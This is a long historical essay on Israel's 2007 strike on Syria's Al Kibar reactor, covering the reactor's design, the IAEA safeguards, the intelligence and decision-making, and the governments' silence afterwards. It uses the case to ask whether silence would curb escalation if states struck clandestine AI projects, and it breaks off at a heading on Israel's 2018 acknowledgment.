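# The 2007 strike on Syria's Al Kibar reactor and whether silence prevents escalation

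## Secret reactors, inspections and unacknowledged force

Shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly finished nuclear reactor at Al Kibar, in the desert of Deir ez-Zor province in eastern Syria. Syria had been building it in secret with North Korean help. The next day the Syrian state news agency announced that air defences had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped some munitions on empty ground. For years, Bashar al-Assad's government denied that any reactor had existed. Israel neither confirmed nor denied the raid until March 2018. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), a New Yorker article based on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials, reports that the strike killed at least ten people and perhaps three dozen. The two countries had fought several wars, and Israeli ministers had acknowledged the risk of another in the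 resolution ordering the strike, but Syria never retaliated and no war followed.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, closed its file on Syria's past nuclear work nineteen years after the strike. Reuters reported in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026) that the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors did so in September 2026, after the authorities that replaced Assad had helped to settle the open questions. The way this type of reactor works explains both what Syria had to hide and why Israel was in a hurry.

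### From natural uranium to plutonium

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can. When a uranium-235 atom splits, it releases fast neutrons, which are much less likely to split other atoms until they are slowed down. A gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor slows them with a large stack of graphite. Channels through the stack hold the fuel rods, and carbon dioxide blown through the channels carries off the heat. Graphite absorbs very few neutrons, so enough remain to keep the reaction going in unenriched fuel.

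Some of the surviving neutrons split more uranium-235, but many are absorbed by the far more plentiful uranium-238. *North Korea's Plutonium Infrastructure*, a study by the research centres VERTIC, CNS and RUSI, explains that a uranium-238 atom that captures a neutron becomes unstable and decays into neptunium, then plutonium. Any uranium-fuelled reactor makes some plutonium this way. Gas-graphite reactors appeal to a weapons programme because they need only modest resources to make plutonium suitable for weapons.

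A country can build a gas-graphite reactor with modest means because the fuel needs no enrichment and the reactor needs no heavy water, the costlier alternative to graphite. The country can therefore skip two difficult industries. Joshua Pollack, in Arms Control Wonk's *Why Does North Korea Have a Gas-Graphite Reactor?* (2009), gives this as the usual explanation for why North Korea chose the design at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. The reactor there was the model for Al Kibar.

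If fuel stays in a reactor core for long, some of the plutonium-239 that bomb designers want captures neutrons and turns into heavier isotopes that they don't want. An operator who wants weapons therefore removes the fuel early. North Korean officials have told visitors that they discharge Yongbyon's fuel after it has produced 600 to 700 megawatt-days of heat per tonne, according to VERTIC, CNS and RUSI. A light-water reactor, the common type in power stations, typically gets about 22,000 megawatt-days from each tonne. Discharging fuel as early as Yongbyon does is a very wasteful way to make electricity. The Yongbyon core holds 50 tonnes of uranium metal, and its operators say they replace the load every two or three years.

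The Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)* puts the Syrian reactor's potential output at one or two weapons' worth of plutonium a year. That figure is too uncertain to rely on heavily, since even for Yongbyon, which inspectors have visited and which is monitored by satellite, outside estimates of total production over more than three decades range from 25 kilograms to nearly 77. There is stronger evidence that Al Kibar's design suited weapons production. Liechtenstein (2026) reported in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the reactor's configuration "very efficient" at producing weapons material, though he added that "intentions cannot be judged".

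A reactor alone is not enough to make a bomb. The plutonium it produces is spread through tonnes of spent fuel so radioactive that handling it directly would make a person ill. Extracting the plutonium requires a second installation, a reprocessing plant, where operators work behind heavy shielding. They chop up the fuel rods, strip off the metal cladding and dissolve the fuel in nitric acid. They then use a solvent to extract the uranium and plutonium together, before separating the plutonium from the uranium. VERTIC, CNS and RUSI assume in their model of the North Korean plant that about 15 per cent of the plutonium is lost during reprocessing.

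No reprocessing plant had been found in Syria at the time of the strike. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the transcript of the session where American officials first presented their evidence to reporters, an intelligence official conceded that there was no reprocessing facility in the Al Kibar region and agreed with a questioner that the project made no sense without one. This may weaken the case for a weapons programme, or it may mean that part of the programme had not yet been discovered. The nuclear-proliferation expert David Albright pointed out to Makovsky that Syria had not let anyone look.

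### Why the danger grows once a reactor runs

Natural uranium is only mildly radioactive, and a reactor without fuel is just concrete, steel and graphite. Once the reactor starts up, splitting atoms produce fragments that include intensely radioactive isotopes of iodine and caesium, which a fire or explosion can spread far downwind.

The Israeli attacks on Iran in June 2025 offered a direct comparison. Israel bombed the Khondab reactor at Arak, which was still under construction and held no nuclear material. Grossi (2025), in *IAEA Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*, told the Security Council the next day that he expected no radiological consequence. But he warned that a direct hit on Bushehr, a working power station with thousands of kilograms of nuclear material on site, could release a very large amount of radioactivity. A hit that cut the two power lines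 feeding the plant could do the same, because the core might then melt. In the worst case, authorities would have to evacuate or shelter people and hand out iodine tablets up to several hundred kilometres away.

In April 2026 Iran told the IAEA of the fourth strike in a matter of weeks at or near its Bushehr nuclear plant. The strike killed a guard, but Global Issues' *UN nuclear agency chief ‘deeply concerned’ by reports of latest attack* (2026) reported that radiation levels had not risen. None of the four strikes reached the core, so the normal readings are little evidence of what would happen if one did.

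Al Kibar stood nine hundred yards from the Euphrates. Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, wanted it destroyed before it went "hot", for fear of poisoning the river. According to Makovsky, Olmert's defence minister, Ehud Barak, told the cabinet that a careful attack soon after start-up would not contaminate the water. Barak's argument had some basis in physics, since a core that has run for a few days holds much less long-lived radioactivity than one that has run for years. But only Syria knew the start date, so Israel could not be sure of attacking soon enough after it. Start-up was therefore a deadline for the attack, and probably also for any attack that Israel hoped to keep secret. The Euphrates flows on into Iraq, and fission products in the air or the water would have revealed to every monitoring station in reach that a reactor had been blown up.

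### What a state must declare, and what can follow if it does not

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III, as reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, also requires them to accept safeguards, which are the declarations, inspections and measurements the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. Each member then signs its own agreement with the IAEA setting out the details.

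Syria has been a party to the treaty since 1969, according to a 2008 editorial by VOA, the American state broadcaster. The editorial quoted Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, as saying that Syria had to report to the agency "the planning and construction of any nuclear facility". In the IAEA's view, as summarised by Nuclear Engineering International, Syria should have declared the reactor as soon as it decided to build one, and supplied more information as the design and construction advanced. An undeclared, unfinished reactor can therefore be a breach years before any uranium arrives. Syria later argued that the building had been a conventional military one, beyond the agency's reach. The IAEA replied that Syria's safeguards agreement contains no exemption for military sites, according to NTI.

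The inspection system is weak at finding what a state has not declared, and it was foreign spies rather than inspectors who discovered Al Kibar. A stronger supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors more information and wider access, but it binds only states that accept it. Syria was not among the 139 states that had signed it by 2011, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*.

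When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director general, who passes it to the Board of Governors. The Board can make a formal finding of non-compliance. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, a paper for a Vienna think tank, describes non-compliance as a material breach, serious enough to bear on international peace and security, and complains that nobody has agreed on a definition. The Board may act if the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, even without evidence of a bomb. The usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities. Up to 2022, the Board had made such findings against six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and, in June 2011, Syria. The IAEA (2024) later restated that the Syrian finding rested on the undeclared construction and the missing design information.

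When the IAEA's Board finds a state in non-compliance, Article XII of the agency's statute requires it to call on the state to correct the violation and to report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does nothing, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment, and the state may lose its rights in the agency. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat, writing on IAEA sanctions, observe that there are practically no other formal penalties. Losing the IAEA's technical help is not much of a threat to a government that got its reactor from North Korea.

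The power to coerce lies with the Security Council, which can impose economic sanctions or authorise force unless one of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) uses its veto. Iran's case shows how slowly the Board and the Council can move together. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but voted to report the breach to the Council only in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Russia and China, which can both veto Council action, voted against. The Board found Syria in non-compliance almost four years after Israel had destroyed the reactor. A government that expects a reactor to start within weeks will see little use in this route, whatever the law may require.

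### Secret, deniable, unacknowledged and open

People call all sorts of things "covert", and the Al Kibar affair contains several that work quite differently.

A *secret* act is one that outsiders do not know happened. For example, in March 2007 agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered the Vienna home of the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission and copied photographs of the reactor from his computer, leaving no trace.

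An act is *deniable* if outsiders can see that something is going on but cannot disprove the responsible state's denial. Syria put thin curtain walls and a false roof around the reactor hall, so satellites recorded a large plain box that Syria could have described as almost any kind of building. The reactor stopped being deniable when photographs of the interior emerged.

An act is *unacknowledged* if whoever carried it out declines to confirm or deny it, whether or not others know who did it. Israel's strike was unacknowledged in this sense, even though Syria's news agency identified the intruders as Israeli the following day. Israel then had no plausible deniability to protect, but it could still decline to acknowledge the strike.

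An *open secret* is a fact that many people know or believe but that the governments concerned will not officially confirm. Israel's nuclear arsenal is the standard example. According to Makovsky, Israel has reportedly had nuclear weapons since about 1967, and one institute estimated in 2012 that it had as many as two hundred warheads, but Israel has never confirmed or denied having any.

An act's level of secrecy can change over time. The Vienna break-in stayed secret until journalists described it. The strike was unacknowledged from its first day and became an open secret within months, with Israeli reporters attributing their reports to "foreign sources".

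The target government knows about an attack even if the attacker does not acknowledge it, but the public has no confirmation. Confirmation matters because of what scholars of international politics call an *audience cost*. The term often refers to what a leader loses by backing down from a public threat. For a bombed state, it is what the leader loses, at home or among allies, by being seen to leave an attack unanswered. That loss is smaller if few people know of the attack, or if they can pretend that it hit nothing important.

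American officials said they had reasoned this way. In the *Background Briefing*, a senior administration official said Washington had kept quiet for seven months because, once the news was public and confirmed, "Syria would feel great pressure to retaliate". The statement is good evidence that officials believed this, but weaker evidence of how Assad would have reacted. The official was also explaining to reporters why most of Congress had heard nothing since the previous autumn, and Makovsky reports that Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, also wanted silence to protect nuclear talks with North Korea.

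### The question about AI

Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have proposed that governments be ready to disable dangerous AI projects by force. Such a project might be clandestine, meaning that its sponsor hides it from other states, whether or not any agreement forbids it. If governments bombed a clandestine AI project, would saying nothing help the target absorb the attack, meaning not respond with force? Or would the conflict escalate anyway, growing in scale or intensity or drawing in more parties?

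No strike on a hidden AI project is publicly known as of December 2026, although one that both sides kept quiet might be hard to recognise. The evidence has to come from strikes on other targets. Al Kibar is the obvious place to start, but the comparison is imperfect. Israeli officials expected Assad to prefer silence partly because publicity about the strike would have exposed the reactor, and with it Syria's breach of its safeguards agreement. No treaty like the NPT obliges a state to declare its AI projects, so a government that lost one might have no violation to hide.

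## The reactor, its discovery and the decision to bomb it

American intelligence agencies collected signs of nuclear dealings between Syria and North Korea for years before they knew what the two countries were building. Officials at the 2008 *Background Briefing* thought the cooperation had probably begun by 1997, while Bashar al-Assad's father, Hafez, was still president. By 2003 they judged that it was probably nuclear, based on who was meeting whom. In 2005 they learned of a joint project somewhere in Deir ez-Zor, searched satellite images of the province and found a large building near the Euphrates that they could not explain. Michael Hayden, CIA director from 2006 to 2009, dates the discovery to 2004. According to his notes, cited in the Ynetnews interview *Ex-CIA director*, American image analysts had labelled the building "enigmatic" that year.

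Syria hid the reactor well. Besides adding a false roof and curtain walls, the builders chose a site in a canyon and raised an earth bank to block the view from the canyon floor. Pipes carried river water to an underground tank, so the site had no obvious cooling system. No power lines left the building, which Hayden thought looked like a Walmart from the air. Oleson (2019), in *The Destruction of Al-Kibar*, adds that Syria posted no visible guards and no anti-aircraft missiles nearby, either of which would have shown analysts that the site was important.

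Very few Syrians knew that the building at Al Kibar was a reactor. Assad gave the project to General Muhammad Suleiman, his adviser on strategic weapons, whom Israeli commandos killed in 2008. Suleiman worked through a network outside the regular armed forces. Couriers on motorcycles carried important messages in wax-sealed envelopes, because Assad believed that Israel listened to every telephone call in Syria. Ynetnews reports that even the army's chief of staff did not know about the reactor, and that when he heard of the raid he thought the Israelis had bombed the wrong place. Most of this account comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to journalists, but some Syrian testimony now fits it. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) cites a former director at Syria's military research centre, who said that staff went to the site for narrow technical jobs and learned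 nothing outside their own fields.

### North Korean help and the claim of Iranian money

The evidence for North Korea's part is strong. American officials said that senior people from Yongbyon had visited Syria several times before construction began in 2001, that North Koreans were buying equipment for an undisclosed Syrian site in 2002, and that a cargo from North Korea probably reached Al Kibar in 2006. A reporter at the briefing suggested that Syria might have managed alone, because the design descends from Calder Hall, an old British reactor whose plans had long been in circulation. The officials cited the whole pattern of contacts in reply. They also had a photograph, taken in Syria, of the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant standing beside the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. They had considered and rejected the idea that North Korea was building the reactor abroad for its own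 use, and said that what it got from the project was "cash".

It is much less certain that some of that cash was Iranian. Oleson repeats a report that an Iranian general who apparently defected around the start of 2007 had said that Iran financed the project, and one Israeli account puts the sum at $2 billion. An adviser to Israel's National Security Council told the Guardian in 2008 that Iran was to receive a share of the plutonium. Ynetnews accepts that Iran provided money but says that Israeli and American officials still disagree over whether Tehran knew what it was buying. The National Interest's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* cites a senior Israeli intelligence officer directly involved in the operation, who said that the evidence confirmed neither an Iranian role nor Iranian knowledge. Neither the CIA's public presentation nor George W. Bush's account of his talks with Olmert mentioned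 Iran. The American and Israeli governments would both have gained from blaming Iran, so their silence is some evidence against the claim, which remains unproven.

### The photographs and the American checks

Until a late stage, Israel knew even less than the United States. It had missed Libya's nuclear programme, which British and American agencies uncovered in 2003, and its embarrassed analysts took another look at other neighbours. In February 2004 some at the Mossad reported that Syria had a programme too, but their chief, Meir Dagan, was sceptical. Amos Yadlin, who headed Israeli military intelligence, recalled in 2026 that Israel's knowledge of the matter in 2006 was "5 or 6 out of 100", according to Al Majalla. His service asked the Mossad for help, which led to the March 2007 break-in at the Vienna home of Syria's atomic energy chief, Ibrahim Othman.

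The break-in yielded about three dozen colour photographs. The Vienna account is based on Makovsky's interviews. The Israeli and German press have reported instead that the Mossad copied plans and hundreds of photographs from a Syrian official's laptop in London in 2006. What the photographs show does not depend on how they were obtained, and the CIA released some of them in April 2008.

The photographs spanned a long period, and some predated the curtain walls, so they showed what the finished building concealed. One shows the top of the reactor vessel before workers poured concrete around the vertical tubes for fuel and control rods. The tubes are arranged in much the same pattern as at Yongbyon. Another shows the vessel's steel liner, wrapped in small water pipes to protect the concrete from heat and radiation. American analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to satellite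 images, which linked the interior photographs to this building.

Bush had gone to war in Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, and he wanted his own agencies to check Israel's claim. "Gotta be secret, and gotta be sure," he told them. Hayden saw that the two orders conflicted, since every extra expert was another person who could leak the secret. CIA technicians checked the pictures for signs of forgery and doubted only one, in which the lettering on a truck looked wrong.

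Zenko, in *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, describes two further tests, using people who knew nothing of the case. A private analyst with a security clearance received the images without the location and answered within days, "That's a North Korean reactor." A group of CIA weapons specialists were told to prove it was something else. They spent a week considering chemical weapons, missiles and a vanity project of Assad's, but the best alternative they could find was a dummy reactor. After that, nobody senior in Washington doubted that Israel was right about the building. According to a CIA review of his memoir, Robert Gates, the defence secretary, later called it "a significant failure" of American intelligence that the US had learned of the reactor from Israel.

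### What "low confidence" meant

On 17 June 2007 Hayden told Bush and his advisers, with high confidence, that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for a decade. He had medium confidence that North Koreans had helped to build the reactor. He also told the president that it was part of a nuclear weapons programme, but with low confidence.

The officials at the *Background Briefing* insisted that they believed the conclusion, and that that last grade measured how much evidence they held. They had dozens of photographs of the reactor, but their case for a weapons programme was an argument by elimination: the building could not supply electricity, it was poorly suited to research, and Syria would hardly have accepted the expense and political risk for anything less than a bomb. They had not found a plant to extract the plutonium or a team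 designing a warhead. Hayden gave the same explanation in Bangor Daily News' *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (2011). The Los Angeles Times called the wording "linguistic fumbling", and it had practical consequences. According to Elliott Abrams, then a deputy national security adviser, Bush expected the phrase to leak after any American raid and critics to say he had bombed another country on weak intelligence.

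Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, asked in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011) why the missing plants reassured anyone. The CIA might not have known where to look, and by the time it found a reprocessing plant the reactor might be running. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman strengthen the point in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (2011). They recall that before 2007 the same analysts had low confidence that Syria and North Korea were cooperating on anything nuclear, and changed their minds only when Israel produced the photographs. The CIA also suspected three other Syrian sites of links to Al Kibar.

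Lewis's suspicion has proved at least half right. Inspectors reported in 2026 that Syria had a fuel plant and planned to reprocess, though they did not report a working reprocessing plant. I think the low grade was a defensible description of the evidence analysts had in June 2007, given what had happened when their predecessors filled gaps in the evidence on Iraq, but it was a poor guide to how dangerous the reactor was.

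Hayden's motives are also disputed. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that Hayden told others he had shaped the briefing to discourage a strike. Hayden replied that this is not what intelligence does. Both versions depend on what participants chose to tell, and Abrams's notes of the meetings are locked away in the National Archives.

### The choice in Washington

The American military expected little difficulty in destroying the building. Covert methods looked less promising. A commando team might be caught or be unable to carry enough explosives, and the CIA's deputy director told the White House that sabotage would probably fail. The remaining options were an air strike by the United States or Israel, or an ultimatum.

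Dick Cheney, the vice-president, wanted American aircraft to bomb the reactor openly. In October 2006 Bush had publicly warned North Korea that he would hold it "fully accountable" for passing on nuclear material. Cheney thought that if the United States now did nothing, Iran and others would learn to ignore such warnings. In an excerpt from his book *Shadow Strike*, Yaakov Katz reports that Olmert told Cheney over dinner that the Americans should keep quiet if Israel acted, and that Cheney replied that everyone had to know if America did. But Cheney and Abrams both recall that no one raised a hand when Bush asked the June meeting who agreed with the vice-president.

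Gates objected mainly because of Iraq. In passages of his memoir quoted in *Robert Gates on How Israel & Saudi Arabia Pressure US into Wars*, he warned that the world would see a strike as "another rash act by a trigger-happy administration" and that it could endanger American efforts in Iraq and Afghanistan. He did not want Israel to attack either. Like Gates, Rice preferred diplomacy. According to Makovsky, the 2006 war against Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia allied with Syria, had shaken her faith in the Israeli army, and she feared a wider war with both Syria and Hezbollah. She also wanted to protect a Middle East peace conference and the North Korean talks.

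The CIA's forecast supported them. Assad had withdrawn his troops from Lebanon under pressure in 2005, and Hayden's analysts thought he could not survive a second humiliation without fighting. Dagan argued that Assad had always avoided direct war with Israel and would do nothing if the attack stayed quiet. Hayden has since said that his analysts were wrong and Dagan was right.

In *Bombing the Syrian Reactor* (2013), Abrams explains why he wanted Israel to carry out the strike. Israel had come out of the 2006 war looking weak, and he thought Iran and Hamas would conclude that it had lost its nerve if the Americans bombed the reactor for it.

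Most of the others favoured an ultimatum, though they seem to have meant different things by it. In Hayden's account, Washington would publish the photographs, give Assad a few days or weeks to dismantle the reactor under inspectors' supervision, and bomb it if he refused. The planning papers that Abrams describes set out a slower route, beginning with a dramatic session of the IAEA's Board and a demand for inspections and a halt to work, then moving to the Security Council, with force still available "in theory". According to Makovsky, Bush decided on 12 July to send an envoy to Damascus and have the Council's five permanent members supervise the dismantling.

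Bush rang Olmert the next morning. The Christian Science Monitor quotes his memoir as saying that bombing a country "with no warning or announced justification would create severe blowback". He told Olmert that he could not justify an attack unless his intelligence agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program". Olmert rejected the plan at once and said that Israel would act.

The accounts of this call differ. Bush remembered Olmert asking him to bomb the compound, while Abrams, who was in the Oval Office, does not remember it that way. Doran, in *Red Light, Green Light*, a review of Katz's book, says Bush promised that "we will not get in your way". At the *Background Briefing*, a senior official said Israel had neither asked for a green light nor received one. But Gates wrote of Bush's "green light to Olmert", in a passage reproduced by the Militarist Monitor. All of these accounts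 come from participants or people who interviewed them. They agree that Bush afterwards dropped the diplomatic plan and ordered his staff to say nothing.

### Could diplomacy have worked in time?

The United States wanted the reactor dismantled or permanently disabled before it began operating. Diplomats would have had to make Assad admit to a building he had gone to great lengths to hide, stop work on it, and let inspectors watch him dismantle it.

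Nobody knew when the reactor would start. Yadlin's service estimated that start-up was about two months away. The pump house and pipeline looked complete in early August, and after that satellite images would have given no further warning of a start, although American analysts thought weeks or months of testing would probably come first. The reactor had still not started on 6 September, eight weeks after Bush's call.

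I very much doubt that the IAEA and the Security Council could have finished in eight weeks. Russia had a veto and was friendly to Syria, and Assad needed only to argue about the terms of an inspection until the reactor was running. After the strike he kept inspectors out for nine months. This suggests he would have used any time he got to stall, although it is not a fair test of an ultimatum, since by then he faced no deadline and no threat of bombing.

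Hayden's short ultimatum could have fitted the time available, and a public refusal by Assad would have given Bush the justification he was worried about. But Assad could have used the delay to rush the reactor's start-up. Abrams expected him to put a kindergarten beside it, and Hayden worried that he would take hostages from among the 7,000 Americans in Syria. The plan also required Washington to publish the photographs, and the CIA's analysts thought that kind of humiliation would push Assad into war. Israel would not agree to publication anyway, so the plan was never tested.

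Bush and Olmert disagreed partly about which deadline mattered. After Hayden's briefing, Bush said the danger was not imminent. He was right about a bomb, since Syria would first have had to run the reactor for months and then extract the plutonium. Olmert's deadline was the reactor's start-up, which was much closer. Diplomacy could have continued after start-up, but with a much weaker threat of force behind it. A government that trusted diplomacy might have accepted this, but Olmert's did not.

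### Olmert, Barak and the cabinet

Olmert was in a weak position to ask for a strike. An official inquiry into the 2006 war had reported in April that he made military decisions hastily, and his approval rating had fallen to 3 per cent. Ehud Barak, who became defence minister in June, was a former prime minister and chief of staff and one of Israel's most decorated soldiers.

Barak agreed that the reactor had to be destroyed, but he wanted to wait so that the army in the north could prepare for Syrian retaliation and Israel could avoid a repeat of the 2006 Lebanon war. Waiting made sense only if he was right that Israel could still attack safely just after the reactor started up.

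Olmert thought that the 2006 war had deterred Hezbollah, and he suspected that Barak had another motive for urging preparation. The inquiry's final report was due around the end of the year. If it forced Olmert out, Barak might become prime minister and take the credit for the raid. Barak told Katz that Olmert was "dead set on attacking and showed little interest in the details". Both men had reputations to defend when they spoke to journalists, but their rivalry doesn't make either argument wrong. Barak's case for preparation was serious if the CIA's forecast of war was correct.

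The security cabinet, whose approval Israel requires for any operation that could lead to war, met about half a dozen times over five weeks. Meanwhile, the secret was getting harder to keep. According to Doran, roughly 2,000 people knew of Al Kibar by the end, and Abrams says Israel finally moved because a leak was imminent. On 1 September, one of Olmert's aides told the White House that preparations were nearly complete.

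On 5 September the ministers voted for the strike, with only Avi Dichter abstaining. They left the method and timing to Olmert, Barak and the foreign minister, Tzipi Livni. The chief of staff then met the three and recommended carrying out the smaller of two plans for an air attack that night. After he left the room, all three voted in favour.

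## The strike and the silence of Israel, Syria and the United States

Just before midnight on 5 September 2007, eight Israeli aircraft took off for Syria. They flew north along the Mediterranean coast, then turned east along the border between Syria and Turkey to avoid radar, while electronic jamming blinded Syria's air defences. Olmert, Barak and Livni followed the flight from "the pit", an underground command room in Tel Aviv that would also have served as Olmert's bunker if the attack had started a war. Between 12.40 and 12.53 a.m. the pilots spoke the code word "Arizona", which meant they had dropped their bombs on the reactor. Israeli officials told Makovsky that Syria did not fire a single air-defence missile.

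Accounts of the raid differ on the aircraft and explosives used. Makovsky lists four F-15s and four F-16s carrying 17 tons of explosives. Ynet's *Israel confirms attacking Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007*, which repeats much of his account, gives the same aircraft but 24 tons. Shoval and Limor (2018), in *After decade of silence, Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site*, report eight F-15s. The Israeli army's statement, quoted by the Boston public broadcaster WGBH, credited "four F-16 jets", which would fit the mixed formation if the army counted only some of the planes. Makovsky puts the death toll at between ten and about three dozen workers. Syria announced that the raid had hurt nobody, so there was no official count to compare with his.

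Ynet reported that the first satellite picture the next morning showed the reactor split in half. Olmert called Bush, who was in Australia, and told him that "something that existed doesn't exist anymore".

### Planning to say nothing

Israel's planners had considered three ways of destroying the reactor: a ground assault by special forces, a wide air strike and a narrow air strike. They nicknamed the air strikes "Fat Shkedi" and "Skinny Shkedi" after the air force chief, Eliezer Shkedi. The army, the Mossad and Livni's foreign ministry all thought Syria was less likely to retaliate if the attack drew less attention. They therefore wanted a "low-signature" operation, which favoured the narrow strike.

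The case for silence rested on how Assad was expected to react. Psychologists who had profiled him for years told the army that he might not retaliate if Israel did not corner him by claiming credit. Israeli security officials said silence would leave him a "zone of denial", and they expected him to have good reasons to keep quiet too. If he said what Israel had hit, he would be admitting that he had hidden a reactor from the IAEA and that Israel had found his most secret project and destroyed it in one night. If both sides kept quiet, he could pretend that the planes had hit nothing important, and Syrians would have little to demand revenge for. Makovsky reports that the planners also took into account that the site was remote and that Assad had stayed out of the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah.

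The army also prepared for this theory to be wrong. According to Shoval and Limor, its working assumption was that Assad would fire missiles at Israel's large cities and that war would follow. It ordered weapons and stepped up training, under the pretext of correcting the failures of 2006, and kept its ground exercises small to avoid alarming Damascus. The psychologists' forecast is famous because it came true, but it was one of several opinions at the time.

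Before the raid, Israel relied on secrecy to preserve surprise. Olmert moved important meetings from his closely watched office to his residence and briefed former prime ministers one at a time. Officials and ministers signed pledges that exposed them to investigation if they leaked. In a 2026 television interview, covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Former prime minister Olmert shares new details of Israel's strike on Syria*, Olmert estimated that about 2,500 people had known of the surveillance of the reactor. He recalled Bush telling him it was "a miracle" that nothing had leaked from the American side. But the secret nearly came out. A senior intelligence official told Ynet that in early September an American journalist asked the Israeli embassy in Washington whether Israel knew of a Syrian military reactor. After that, the cabinet could no longer wait.

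After the strike, silence was no longer needed to preserve surprise, and its purpose was to withhold official confirmation. Israel's main tool was military censorship, which requires Israeli journalists to clear sensitive security stories before publishing them. The censor had no power over foreign journalists, and Israeli newspapers could quote their reports, so the story got out without the Israeli government confirming it.

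Publicizing the raid might have raised Olmert's dismal approval rating. But according to Bush's memoir, Olmert rejected a suggestion to go public and asked for "total secrecy" because he did not want to back Syria into a corner. His willingness to forgo the political benefit suggests he believed silence would help prevent escalation.

### What each government said, and when

Syria was the first to comment, on 6 September, when its state news agency claimed that Syria had driven off Israeli planes over empty desert and that they had caused no casualties or damage. Al Kibar was so remote that Syria could perhaps have said nothing. Instead it named Israel and claimed a small victory, so by its own account it had no injury to avenge.

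The Israeli government said nothing, but claims that Israel had attacked a reactor surfaced within days. Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, told a television interviewer that he had been briefed on the successful attack. Ynet leaves open whether this was a slip. By early October, according to WGBH, American news organisations were discussing a reactor of possibly North Korean design. NTI attributes the emerging explanation mainly to leaks by officials.

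Assad first commented publicly on 1 October, in a BBC interview. He said that Israeli warplanes had bombed an unused military building and that Syria reserved the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "missile for missile and bomb for bomb". VOA's *Syria's Assad*, a news report on the interview, already mentioned unconfirmed reports that the target had been nuclear.

Assad had now contradicted his own news agency, which had reported no damage. Syria's ambassador to the United Nations, Bashar Ja'afari, still insisted that Israel had bombed nothing and that Syrian fire had forced its planes to drop their munitions and fuel tanks. These contradictions suggest that the Syrian government had not agreed on a story. So few Syrians knew about the reactor that perhaps nobody could tell the ambassador what to conceal.

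On 2 October, Israel's military censor confirmed that an attack had taken place but still withheld the target, according to *Israeli Attack on Syria*, an analysis from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Israeli newspapers could now report, without citing a foreign source, that their air force had struck Syria, so the usual statement that Israel kept silent until 2018 needs qualifying. But the government did not claim the raid, and the censor had released only what Assad had conceded the day before. The target was the one fact he was still denying.

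The raid was therefore an open secret within four weeks, but Israel refused for more than ten years to say officially that it had destroyed a reactor.

### The American disclosure

Washington also kept quiet. In September and October 2007 the administration briefed only 22 senior members of Congress. Cheney wanted to publish the evidence because it showed what North Korea had been doing. Rice, with the North Korean talks in mind, argued for honouring Olmert's request for silence and, according to Makovsky, won.

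But the United States did raise its concerns with North Korea, beginning in September 2007, Rice wrote in the US State Department's *Syria's clandestine nuclear program* (2008), a cable she sent to American embassies the following April. The North Koreans answered that they had no such cooperation under way. Olmert wanted silence in order to spare Assad, but Rice was trying to protect the talks, so it is hard to know how long the Americans would have kept quiet for Israel's sake alone.

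Bush eventually asked Olmert for permission to tell more members of Congress, and Olmert agreed. On 24 April 2008 officials briefed several committees and then reporters, with photographs and a video. At the *Background Briefing* a senior official said the risk of a wider conflict had receded. He hoped publicity would push North Korea to give a full account of its nuclear programmes and help build pressure on Iran and Syria.

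The Washington Times (2008) reported that leading members of Congress were complaining of a "veil of secrecy". In The Washington Times' *Nuclear disclosure* (2008), administration officials attributed the timing of the disclosure to pressure from Congress and rising tension in the Middle East, while congressional aides suspected an attempt to "inoculate" the North Korean talks against critics. All of these motives could have played a part.

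Even then, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued on the record the day of the briefing, called the reactor "damaged beyond repair" without naming an attacker. Officials at the briefing spoke openly of an Israeli air strike, but reporters could not identify them. Rice's cable set the same rule for embassies. Diplomats could discuss the Israeli mission with reporters only on background, and on the record they were to use the White House text. Newspaper readers could not have doubted who carried out the strike, so the care over wording only makes sense if Washington still thought that official confirmation mattered.

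The administration had also shown its evidence to the Syrian ambassador in Washington, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. He called the allegations "a fantasy". Assad told a Qatari newspaper that the site was a military one under construction. The Associated Press (2008) quoted him asking whether it was logical to leave a nuclear site without anti-aircraft guns. Syria had left out the guns as part of the disguise. Asked about Syria's response, Assad repeated that retaliation did not mean a bomb for a bomb. Reuters' *Syria's President Assad tells newspaper bombed site not nuclear* quotes him as adding, "We do not say that we will retaliate, i.e. we will bomb."

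### Israel's acknowledgment in 2018

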